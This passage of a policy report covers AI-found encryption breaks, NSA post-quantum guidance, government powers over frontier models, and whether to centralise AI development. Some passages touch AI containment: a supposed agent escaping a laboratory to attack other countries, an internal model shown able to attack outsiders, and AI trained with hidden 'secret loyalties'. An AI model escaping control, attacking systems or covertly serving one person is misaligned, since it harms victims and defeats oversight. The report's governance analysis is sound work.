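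They are also compatible because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have the means, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA said that adversaries were already doing this. Suppose a ministry sends a message in December 2026 that must stay secret for 25 years, and breaking its encryption becomes practical in 2036. There was no immediate threat when the ministry sent the message, but an adversary who recorded it can read it 15 years too soon. The risk is much smaller for a shop that sends a password it will change next month.

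Subtracting the window from the defence time therefore understates the danger to secrets. If the ministry finishes replacing its encryption in 2035, a year before the break, the calculation gives an exposure of zero. But the new encryption protects only what the ministry sends from then on, and everything an adversary recorded earlier becomes readable in 2036. By contrast, an attacker who learns to forge signatures can do harm only while devices still accept the old method.

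The NSA told operators to list every system that uses vulnerable encryption, start with upgrades they can deploy quickly and widely, and isolate systems they cannot fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, new equipment must have enough memory and processing power to accept future encryption methods. This is part of cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an encryption method without replacing the whole system.

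The NSA still prescribed ML-KEM and ML-DSA two days after Anthropic reported less confidence in the mathematics behind them. CIRG gives a good reason to move to them anyway: a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine methods built on different mathematics so that a weakness in one does not necessarily expose the data.

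Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said in a joint statement that they "strongly support" the government's guidance, and urged organisations to adopt NIST's standards as soon as possible. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) gives the full text. The companies run much of the internet's infrastructure, so they can make many of the changes themselves.

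Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also told companies to continue moving to post-quantum methods. It said Anthropic's attack would need processing resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". But the NCSC was assessing the published lattice papers, so its reassurance does not cover the discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately to the US government.

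### What is confirmed and what is rumour

The agencies did not name the companies or the encryption methods affected. An unnamed US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." He said he could not yet give all the details.

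This was the position on 3 December:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a theoretical attack on structured lattices | Published, with an initial outside review |
| AI companies privately disclosed discoveries that affect encryption in use | Stated by the US government, without details |
| The NSA's warning concerns something other than the lattice papers | Stated by one unnamed official |
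| A laboratory has a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA | Rumour, with no public evidence |
| Laboratories hold other, more dangerous breaks | Rumour |

Aaronson is the best-known source for the last claim. According to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*, he was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had undisclosed breakthroughs in cryptography, but did not know exactly what they were. He was right that a theoretical result was coming. That adds to his credibility but does not confirm the more alarming reports, which he described as rumours.

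Birch points to another possible sign, which is that a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI had released included none on cryptography. OpenAI might have been withholding results, but it might equally have found none or not looked.

The NSA's guidance is some evidence against the rumour about RSA. Matishak and Martin report that the agency suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods. Longer keys add little protection against a very fast factoring method. If the work grew with the cube of the key's length, for example, breaking a 3,072-bit key would take only about 3.4 times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit one. The agency would be unlikely to suggest this stopgap if it knew of such a method, unless it was trying to hide the discovery. A smaller improvement that threatened only shorter keys would fit the advice better,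 but this too is speculation.

Some coverage went well beyond the evidence. For example, the NSA's statement does not support the headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. The agency had said that the discoveries affected the security of some systems, which could mean anything from a small theoretical gain to a working attack.

### Why the window is too short

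The US government had already set deadlines for replacing old encryption. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on the move to post-quantum methods. The most important systems must use these methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. The earlier deadline for key agreement makes sense because attackers can already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, which threatens secrets but not signatures.

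If each deadline falls at the end of its year, they were about 49, 61 and 109 months away when the NSA issued its warning. Suppose one of the private discoveries is a practical attack, and everyone who knows of it keeps it from attackers for another 12 months. Systems that meet their deadlines exactly would then be exposed for about 37, 49 and 97 months. If the secrecy lasted 24 months, they would still be exposed for about 25, 37 and 85 months.

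Even 12 months may be optimistic. Mythos Preview took 60 hours for the HAWK attack, so a rival with an equally capable model might repeat a discovery within days of starting. Someone could also leak the method in conversation. A rival could take much longer on a problem harder than HAWK, but few people would plan on nine years.

If the private discoveries are as impractical as the lattice attack, none of this exposure has begun. Even then, the deadlines are too late for data that must stay secret for decades, because adversaries are recording it now.

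Some defenders can move much faster than the deadlines require. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google brought its recommended date forward to 2029 in March. Post-quantum encryption protected over 35% of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled in 2025 (Cloudflare, *Prepping for post-quantum*, 2025). Browsers and websites can change their encryption through software updates. Devices with a signature method built into the hardware are the slowest to change, since their owners may have to replace them. The NCSC gives large organisations until 2028 to have a plan and until 2035 to carry it out.

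### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Secrecy does have some value if the discovery is a working attack, because it keeps the method from criminals while the companies that know about it upgrade the most widely used systems. Cloudflare, for example, could start as soon as it was briefed, and it can protect millions of people who have never heard of ML-KEM.

A hospital or small software company outside that circle has only the general advice to move to post-quantum methods. This is the right remedy for several possible discoveries, so the hospital can start without knowing which one is real. But it does not know which system to replace first or how much to spend on moving quickly. Until it finishes, it may keep sending medical records over a weak connection that somebody is recording. Each month that officials delay a useful warning gives an attacker more data to read later.

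Vague warnings also do damage when the danger is small. Peikert argued that uncertainty makes it harder to decide which methods to trust and could make people abandon sound ones. An organisation that replaces the wrong system in a panic uses money and engineers it needs elsewhere, and may introduce new mistakes.

Officials could name the affected method and key sizes while keeping the attack itself secret. The main objection is that this would give rivals and foreign agencies a target. That objection is weaker for RSA and elliptic curves, because everyone already knows they are worth attacking, but confirming that an attack exists would still encourage others to spend more on finding it. Naming a little-known method reveals more, but fewer people have to replace it.

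A laboratory can also prove some claims without publishing its method. A laboratory that says it can break RSA could factor a large public challenge number and publish the factors, which anyone can check by multiplication. In September, Weis factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help and up to 2,048 graphics processors. This was an impressive use of a known algorithm, but it did not threaten the 2,048-bit keys in everyday use. Factoring a 2,048-bit challenge number would settle the rumour about RSA, but it would also alert attackers.

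Governments may also want to exploit a weak encryption method themselves, as they do with some software flaws. Birch illustrates this with the Zimmermann telegram of 1917. Britain had broken the German code and read Germany's offer to Mexico of an alliance against the United States. It wanted to tell the Americans without the Germans learning that their code was broken, so it made the leak appear to come from the Mexican telegraph company.

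The NSA has publicly called for older encryption to be replaced. Foreign governments can follow the same advice, which is evidence that the NSA has no plan today to use the discoveries to read other people's messages. But outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies are withholding the details to protect users or to spy. If the agencies had to name the affected method by a fixed date, and an independent cryptographer reviewed any extension, it would be harder for them to use protecting users as a cover for spying.

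## Which agencies act, at which level, and with what powers

The agencies that warned about encryption in December 2026 have very different powers. The NSA can order changes to the US government's most sensitive networks, and CISA can give orders to ordinary civilian departments. They can't make a private hospital upgrade its software, and they can't take an AI model off the market. To use a containment window well, governments therefore need several bodies with different jobs and someone who can make them work together.

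### Testing a model and getting information

CAISI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In June 2026, President Trump gave a different agency, the NSA, the job of deciding which models the US government should examine. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director designates models as "covered frontier models" if their hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The NSA knows how the best attackers work, which helps it judge whether a model would make them more capable. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has the motive Ball describes for keeping flaws secret. The order sets up no equivalent procedure for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

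If a developer refuses to cooperate, the US government may be able to compel it to hand over information. LawAI, a legal research institute, surveyed the available powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, starting with the Defense Production Act. This Korean War-era law gives the president broad influence over industry, and Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden relied on the Act for his reporting order, which President Trump later revoked.

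LawAI considers the main legal objections to Biden's order weak, but it notes that governments had mostly used section 705 of the Defense Production Act for one-off surveys of an industry, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. The 2019 renewal of the Act ran only until September 2025, so the power depends on Congress continuing to extend it. The reports also cover only what the developer has tested for, so an official who suspects an ability that nobody has tested needs access to the model.

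### Warning and protecting those at risk

CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, which can, for example, require civilian federal departments to install a patch by a set date. CISA can usually only advise private companies, which run much of the country's critical infrastructure. It can subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns a vulnerable device, but the owner doesn't have to act on CISA's warning.

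The June order directed CISA to help US states, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A holder is unlikely to include such organisations among its own partners.

The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritise patches. It works only with companies that choose to join. The clearinghouse could ease the bottleneck Project Glasswing ran into. If ten companies scan the same open-source program, it can send the program's maintainers one checked report instead of ten unchecked ones.

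The NSA protects national security systems, including classified, military and intelligence networks, and can issue binding directives for them. Britain also combines spying and cyber defence, since the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Germany keeps its cybersecurity office outside its foreign intelligence service, which makes it harder for spies to delay a warning.

European authorities have more power over private operators. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, national regulators can give binding instructions to essential companies, such as power suppliers, and fine those that disobey. British regulators can issue enforcement notices to operators of essential services, while the NCSC advises.

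### Restricting a model

The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June can also cover posting non-public data on the internet. But LawAI points out that the rules generally exempt software that is available to everyone without restrictions. Commerce can therefore stop a company from selling foreigners access to a closed model, but generally cannot stop it from publishing the weights for anyone to download, even though publication cannot be reversed.

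The president could also, in theory, use the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or to order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. LawAI calls this unprecedented and unlikely. No president has used the power to allocate materials since the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used its related power over contracts to get more goods made, never to stop a company from making something.

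Section 708 of the same Act is better suited to a case where several developers have the capability. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Five developers could use it to agree on a common period of staged access, or even a pause in training.

Together, these powers do not create a licensing system. LawAI concludes that comprehensive oversight would need new legislation, and the June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Britain has no AI law under which a minister could withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model.

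### Banks and public health

The Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators can examine a bank and order it to fix its security. Banks must tell their regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, so officials can see whether one attack is part of a wave. If an attack leaves a sound bank short of cash, the Federal Reserve can lend to it. But a loan cannot restore account records that an attacker has corrupted, so banks also need backups that attackers cannot reach.

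Bank regulators have no authority over an AI developer merely because its model could be used against banks. They have more influence if banks depend on the developer. EU and British laws let supervisors oversee technology suppliers whose failure could threaten many banks at once, and US regulators can examine firms that provide certain services to banks.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the main US body for biological dangers. During the pandemic, HHS and the emergency agency FEMA used the Defense Production Act to make companies produce masks and ventilators on a government timetable. LawAI also records that the Defense Department awarded $133 million for masks in April 2020 and $138 million for vaccine supplies in May, after the virus had already spread. With a warning from an AI developer, the government could order supplies before an outbreak, but only if the warning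 reached health officials, and the June order names no health agency.

Health officials also have little control over the model itself. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess certain dangerous pathogens, not models that explain how to make them. LawAI ranks this programme among the less promising tools for overseeing AI. The EU's health emergency authority, HERA, can prepare and buy medical supplies, while national governments run the hospitals that use them.

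### The federal testing process and the September accord

The June order describes a voluntary process with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other agencies.
3. If it is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
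4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although some news reports describe this as a review before public release, which comes later. Officials would therefore see a model like Mythos Preview before the first outside defenders did. If a developer never plans to release a model, there is no release date from which to count the 30 days, even though such a model can attack outsiders, as OpenAI's internal model showed in July.

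The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. The White House had finished a framework by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* cites a report that the framework covers only closed models and that the exemption for open ones is probably meant to help the US compete with China.

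A voluntary US review would have little effect on Chinese developers anyway. But Meta and Nvidia also develop open models, and the exemption removes the only chance to test those.

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four things each company promised:

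- controls to monitor what its models can do, during training as well as deployment, and to keep them from hacking;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it applies to training, so it addresses some of the danger from the holder that the June order misses. But its promises are voluntary, and each company reports to its own board. A government that relies on the accord could learn of a dangerous capability only when the company chooses to disclose it.

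CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would put the controls in place, all by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aimed to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. Officials can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but the deadlines don't ensure that the auditor sees the unreleased models and complete logs, which matters more.

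The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, proposes to examine a related requirement that laboratories tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. This requirement would cover failures of containment, but not the discovery of a new capability in a model that is still secure.

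*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted the charter. The task force has 120 days to report to the president, so its proposals are due around February 2027. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, has said that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. He promised that the government would not just wait "for the companies to tell us they've done their work" (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

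Congress could make such duties permanent. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to rework the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A group of business leaders also wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

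Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a law on frontier AI will need Republican support. The bill's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

### How the federal arrangement can fail

The first weakness is that nobody is clearly in charge. The June order made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for designing the testing process, and required them only to consult the Commerce Department. Ten days later, Commerce used its own export powers to force the year's most important restriction. The National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, cannot command any of them.

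Putting Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the task force may help, but coordinating policy and writing a report are different from deciding what to do about a particular model. A company with an urgent discovery could reasonably call CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director or Clayton. The government should name one office that receives such reports at any hour and must pass them to the other agencies within a day. That office would not need to have the final say on restrictions.

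In August, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that developers who had not seen it would not volunteer for review. Those are the developers the government knows least about. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. After the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

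Governments have a reason to keep the test questions secret: developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn what worries the government most. These risks do not apply to the rest of the process. Developers need to know which models officials want to see, how long a review takes and how to challenge the result, and none of this would help an attacker.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It also objects to the lack of public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before officials decide. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers.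 The paper also recommends that NIST publish what an organisation must do to qualify as a partner. This would take more time, but would make it harder for the government or the leading company to give early access to its friends.

Case-by-case decisions make secrecy worse. Developers had no published rule from which to predict Commerce's withdrawal of Fable 5 or the White House's approval of the first users of GPT-5.6 later that month. People who want more regulation and people who want less both object to this approach. In August, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told his followers that the US still lacked a "statutory, predictable process", The Standard reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, described the secret framework to Semafor as a "de facto licensing regime".

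Finally, the testers lack staff and stability. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that the centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its first director of 2026 lasted only days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The post had no permanent holder in November, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. In the earlier invented example, a good test was worth up to $36 million per report, more than three years of this budget.

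In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, partly because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move might bring the centre more money and get its results to decision-makers faster, but critics told the Associated Press that it might also lead officials to alter or hide unwelcome findings. Publishing the results, without details that would help attackers, would let outsiders see whether that was happening.

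### US states and their size thresholds

California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier AI, so a developer may have to satisfy several sets of rules. The laws rely mainly on reports and published plans. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. Under the same law, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act will require safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

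These duties apply above certain sizes, as does the EU's AI Act:

| Law | Computation used in training | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | No minimum |

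A capable model can fall below all of these figures. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was the base for the company's leading system of early 2025. DeepSeek reports that V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

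Better algorithms widen the gap every year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the computation needed to reach it halves every eight months. After 16 months, a developer can build an equally dangerous model without crossing California's threshold. After about three and a half years, such a model also falls below the EU's threshold. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

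The state laws also have a gap in how they cover dangerous capabilities. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers things that have gone wrong. Discovering that a secure model can break into most software does not count as an incident, even though defenders need to know about it.

US states are more useful for defence. They regulate many utilities, run public hospitals and can pay for local upgrades. They can do this without secret information about the model, because the advice to install patches and keep backups is the same whichever laboratory made the discovery.

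The US federal government has tried to limit the states' role. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with "onerous" laws, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. The order did not overturn any of those laws, since that takes Congress or a court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from June that would have temporarily suspended certain state laws.

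The reworked FRONTIER Act would override only US state laws that are less strict than its own rules, which would set a national minimum while letting states go further. Overriding all state laws would give developers a single set of rules, but if the federal duties were voluntary, it would remove the only binding ones.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the clearest legal power over general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model trained with less compute, based on its capabilities or number of users, so they can cover a small laboratory that develops a dangerous model.

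Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can act in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents and test results.
2. If these are not enough, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. It asks the developer to reduce a serious risk.
4. It has the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It fines a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

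Each stage produces evidence for the next, which the US order of June lacked. But this process is slow, because a developer can spend weeks answering questions while its model remains on sale.

The EU AI Act's rules apply to models on the EU market. A company that gives European businesses early access to a model probably places it on that market, but a company that keeps a model for its own staff in California may not. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before release. The Commission would therefore have had little power over an American company's internal tests in July, even though the software being tested could attack European targets.

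### Agreements between governments

National law cannot reach a foreign developer directly, so governments need other ways to influence one another. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel is most useful when both sides want the same outcome. If an agent escapes from a laboratory and attacks systems in the other country, a quick message can show that the attack was an accident and help the victim stop it.

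The two governments have less reason to tell each other about a new hacking capability their own spies could use. They might still agree to give notice before a company publishes the weights of a model that meets a shared threshold for danger. Chinese hospitals and banks also run software with unpatched flaws, so China would benefit from time to prepare. The governments could describe the systems at risk without explaining how to attack them.

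Governments that trust each other can share more. The US, the UK, the EU, Japan and several others founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to work on common testing methods. China is not a member. The network cannot give developers orders, but common tests let one institute use another's results. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how two institutes can examine a foreign model once it is available, without permission from the developer's government.

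For a window of a few months, an agreement among a few governments to notify one another is more realistic than a new international organisation for AI, which would first have to negotiate its membership. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* draws on the history of other international bodies and finds that centralisation has advantages in efficiency and political power. But a central organisation can be slow and hard to change, and strict rules make countries less willing to join. The paper warns that getting stuck with a bad central body could be worse than having several.

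Controls on chips give the US some indirect influence over foreign developers. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress want to permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. A ban could delay the next Chinese model, but it would not stop people from running weights that are already public on chips they already have.

### Matching the response to the situation

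Which level should lead depends on how many developers hold the capability and whether one government can reach them all:

| Situation | Who should lead | What to do first | What control of developers can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domestic holder | The national government | Test the model, check its containment and warn software makers | A great deal, because one agreement or order covers the only holder |
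| Several domestic holders | The national government | Collect reports from all of them and set common terms for staged access | A good deal, if the terms bind every holder |
| Many small laboratories | National agencies, with US states helping local services | Speed up patching, protect essential services and test new models | Little, because officials will probably miss some |
| Open weights released abroad | National defence agencies, alongside talks between governments | Patch or isolate exposed systems and seek notice of the next release | Nothing for copies already downloaded |

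The second and third rows differ because controls have to bind every holder. If officials have a 90% chance of finding each holder and getting it to comply, independently of the others, their chance of controlling all of them is 81% with two holders, 59% with five and 12% with twenty. Controlling the developers they know about may still delay the spread, but a defence plan that assumes complete control would usually fail.

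When open weights are released abroad, even perfect control of domestic developers would not help, and restricting an equally capable domestic model could leave defenders worse off. The national government should instead help defenders use the best available tools and focus on the most exposed systems.

These situations can follow one another within months. One domestic organisation might be the only holder of a dangerous capability in April, and a comparable open-weight model might be available by August. The government should therefore start the defensive work in the first situation, while control still gains time.

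In all four situations, officials still need reports on internal use, because none of these responses removes the danger from the holder.

### How a measure should end

A restriction that made sense when a capability had only one holder can become harmless or damaging once the situation changes. The order imposing it should therefore state which capability justifies it, who will review it, what evidence would justify lifting it, and when it will lapse unless renewed.

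Suppose officials restrict a model on 1 March because it can turn browser flaws into working attacks and no public model can. With illustrative dates, the order could work like this:

1. **By 15 March**, government testers have to reproduce the danger and run the same test on public models. If they cannot show that the restricted model adds anything, the order lapses.
2. **Every 60 days after that**, the agency that issued the order has to present new evidence to a separate reviewer. Without the reviewer's approval, the order lapses.
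3. **At any time**, the developer, software makers or defenders can ask for an early review if they have new evidence.

The government should lift the restriction on any one of three findings. The first is that defenders have finished, for example because 95% of users have installed the patched browser. The second is that the developer's safeguards withstand an agreed number of hours of attack by skilled testers. The third is that a model anyone can download passes the same capability test, so the restriction no longer keeps the capability from attackers. In that case the danger has grown, and the government should step up the defence at the same time as it lifts the restriction.

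The evidence should come from software makers, who know how many users have installed a patch; testers, who can compare the models; and the holder, which can report attempts to break its safeguards. The holder wants the restriction to end and the agency may not want to admit a mistake, so neither should decide alone whether to lift it. A research centre like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes could review the technical evidence, and a small panel outside the agency could make the decision.

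US courts provide only a limited check on export controls, because the law exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. Congress could let companies use the Act to challenge orders against AI models, with a judge reviewing the classified evidence in private.

An end date achieves little if the official who issued the order can extend it without new evidence. US national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. The reviewer should therefore have to approve each extension, and the order should lapse if nobody decides.

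Defensive measures should have no automatic end date. An order to replace weak encryption should last until the organisation has replaced it, because a fixed end date would reward organisations that delayed. The duty to report dangerous capabilities should also stay in place, because reporting takes little effort and the government will need it again when the next model is ready.

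## Whether a single project would be better

The measures discussed so far don't change the number of developers, so officials have to respond each time one of them finds a dangerous capability. A government could instead reduce the number of organisations that might come to hold one. The most far-reaching state response is centralised development, in which one project or a very few do all the frontier work.

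A single project would come too late for a capability that already exists, so the case for centralising depends on capabilities that nobody has yet. Haydn Belfield, who proposes a version of such a project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects his institutions to take years or decades to build, while the windows of 2026 lasted months.

### Forms of centralisation

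In a national project, the government merges the frontier work of the leading companies or closes all but one of them. Belfield thinks this is unlikely in the United States. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would start a long legal and political fight.

He expects a public-private partnership instead, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The US government would lead, allies would share the cost, and companies would do the work and profit from it. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

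A more limited form centralises only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model most of its general ability. One body would pre-train the largest models and test their safety, and many private companies would then adapt those models and sell access. The companies would still compete, but a dangerous capability would not stay with one holder. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, so the central body would probably be the first to hold such a skill, and every company that received the model's weights would then hold it too.

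In an international project, several governments own and oversee the work together.

A strict licence that several companies can obtain is not centralisation in this sense, because several organisations still have powerful models. That difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about concentrated power. Some people object that rules strict enough to decide who trains which model amount to centralisation, and such rules do put one authority in charge of training.

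### Racing at home and with China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They are writing about AGI, which would be much more powerful than a model that is good at hacking.

With no Western competitor, a single project should face less of the pressure to cut corners that the race models describe. Hadshar and Davidson expect some improvement, but perhaps not much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or sell to customers who can tell which products are safer.

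The comparison therefore depends on how well a government would regulate several companies. In December 2026, the main US federal arrangements for frontier developers were still voluntary. In a later exchange with a critic, one of the pair had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A country with a larger lead can slow down at a dangerous moment and still be ahead. Pooling all of the West's chips might enlarge the US lead and so reduce the pressure to race, even though it speeds up development.

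A rough calculation shows how a merged project could start ahead of separate companies and later fall behind. Suppose three equally large companies merge, which triples the computing power behind the best model. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, tripling the computing power is worth about 13 months of algorithmic progress (log₂ 3 × 8). But if bureaucracy and the loss of rival approaches make the merged project improve its algorithms at half the old pace, it would lose that lead after about 25 months and then fall behind where the separate companies would have been.

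China might also respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, however large its lead. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

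### Concentration of power

Their main objection to a single project is that it would have too much power. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can follow one project more closely than five.

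In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. Rival companies with similar expertise are more likely to detect this than a project's own staff.

*AI centralization and the One Ring* compares a successful single project to Tolkien's ring, which was powerful enough to control the rest of the world. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but it acknowledges that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

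A government could try to limit the project's power by law, for example by letting many companies sell access to the models and forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But competing companies have to sell good products to survive, whereas a project with no rivals would sell them only as long as the rules required it. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

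The objection is weaker if power is going to concentrate anyway. Belfield points out that even in 2024, only four or five technology giants and their partners could work at the frontier. Going from four projects to one would still be a large step, because it would leave no competitors.

### Security against theft

A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and the government would probably protect it with its best security. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign agencies might attack it earlier. A government could instead require strong security at several companies and help them achieve it. Belfield thinks companies will not adopt the highest levels of protection unless the government requires the same of their competitors, because the vetting and the cramped, windowless secure rooms would drive away staff.

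One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis replied with an invented example in which attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the attackers have to divide their effort, so their chance falls to 33% at each. The chance of at least one theft is still 70%, assuming the attempts are independent. A single project would have to be a much more tempting target for its risk of theft to exceed that.

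But if pooling chips brings a dangerous capability forward by a year, the project has a year less to build its defences. A fair comparison would use each arrangement's security when it first has the capability, rather than on the same date.

Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to protect better against criminals and weaker states than against China. Better security keeps out attackers with few resources, but China has plenty and would have a stronger motive to attack.

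### How sure they are

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development is "probably net bad", because they think its benefits are too small to justify the concentration of power. They are more confident that the question is open and that nobody should be very sure centralising would be good.

They list several ways they could be wrong. Only a single project might be secure enough, regulation of separate companies might fail, and China might be unable to speed up. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project, because the risk of losing control of AI would then outweigh the risk of people abusing power.

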